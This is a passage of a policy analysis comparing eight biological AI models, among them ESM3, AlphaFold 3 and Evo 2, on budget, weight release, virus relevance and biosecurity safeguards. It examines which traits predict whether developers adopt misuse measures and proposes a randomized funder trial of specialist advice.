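The table compares eight biological AI models or releases. It leaves out frontier LLMs, whose developers work on a different scale. "High" virus relevance means the model works with whole viral genomes, and "medium" means it works with proteins in general, including viral ones. "None known" means no public account cited here describes one, so some of these entries may be wrong.

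| Model and developer | Budget | Safety staff | Virus relevance | Prominence | Weights | Biosecurity specialist involved | Specific measures against misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein Set Transformer, University of Wisconsin–Madison | Small | None known | High | Low | Open | None known | Risk review |
| ESM-2, Meta | Large | None known | Medium | High | Open | None known | None known |
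| ESM3, EvolutionaryScale | Large | None known | Medium | High | Open for smallest version only | None known | Filtered data, server filter |
| AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind | Large | Yes | Medium | High | On request | Yes | Risk review, server filter |
| Evo 2, Arc Institute with universities and Nvidia | Large | None known | High | High | Open | Yes | Filtered data, risk review, tests |
| Proteina-Complexa, Nvidia | Large | None known | Medium | High | Open | None known | None known |
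| ESMC and ESMFold2, Biohub | Large | Yes | Medium | High | Open | Yes | Risk review, tests, server filter |
| RFD4-Proteina, University of Washington and Nvidia | Large | None known | Medium | High | Open | None known | None known |

Five of the eight models have at least one specific measure against misuse. The next table shows how well each trait separates those five from the other three. A model counts as correctly classified if it has both the trait and a measure, or neither.

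| Trait | Models with the trait that have a measure | Models without the trait that have a measure | Correct cases out of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company is the lead developer | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 |
| Large budget | 4 of 7 | 1 of 1 | 4 |
| High prominence | 4 of 7 | 1 of 1 | 4 |
| Known safety staff | 2 of 2 | 3 of 6 | 5 |
| High virus relevance | 2 of 2 | 3 of 6 | 5 |
| Restricted weights | 2 of 2 | 3 of 6 | 5 |
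| Biosecurity specialist involved | 3 of 3 | 2 of 5 | 6 |

The involvement of a biosecurity specialist best predicts whether a model has a safeguard, and employer type predicts it worst. Even so, specialist involvement predicts only slightly better than guessing that every model has one, which would be right for five of the eight models. All three models that specialists worked on have a safeguard, but there would be about an 18% chance of that even if specialists made no difference.

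The link between involving specialists and adopting safeguards is also partly circular, because a developer who consults biosecurity experts about a model's dangers has already begun a risk review. Evo 2 is better evidence of the link because its developers excluded data, which is a separate step from having a specialist on the team. General contact with the biosecurity field seems to matter less than having a specialist work on the particular model. The Institute for Protein Design has had plenty of contact with the field, but no specialist is publicly known to have had a role in RFD4-Proteina.

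The effects of budget and prominence can't be separated here, because the same seven models score high on both. Both factors may still matter across the whole field, where most models are obscure and cheap. Virus relevance is a judgment based on what went into each model, and as Aharony points out, few researchers have directly measured what biological models enable people to do.

How a developer releases a model predicts which kind of safeguard it uses better than whether it uses one at all. All three developers with a filter, Google DeepMind, EvolutionaryScale and Biohub, ran a server. The developers who only published weights relied on risk reviews or filtered data. This pattern is partly true by definition, but it means that counting only filters would make open developers look less careful than they are.

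Eight cases are too few to settle any of this, and they aren't independent. Nvidia took part in three of them, and much the same team built the models from Meta, EvolutionaryScale and Biohub. Pannu is an author on two of the three releases with a biosecurity specialist, so one person's work could account for much of that result. The cases also needed enough public information to discuss, which favors developers who document what they do. Even a crude rule like "released after 2023" gets six of the eight right.

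A funder such as CEPI or UKRI could run a much better test of whether specialist advice leads developers to adopt safeguards. It could offer free advice from a biosecurity specialist to a randomly chosen half of the groups it pays to build biological models, before they begin training. If those groups excluded risky data or restricted access to their models noticeably more often than the rest, the advice would be the likely cause, whether the groups worked at universities or companies.
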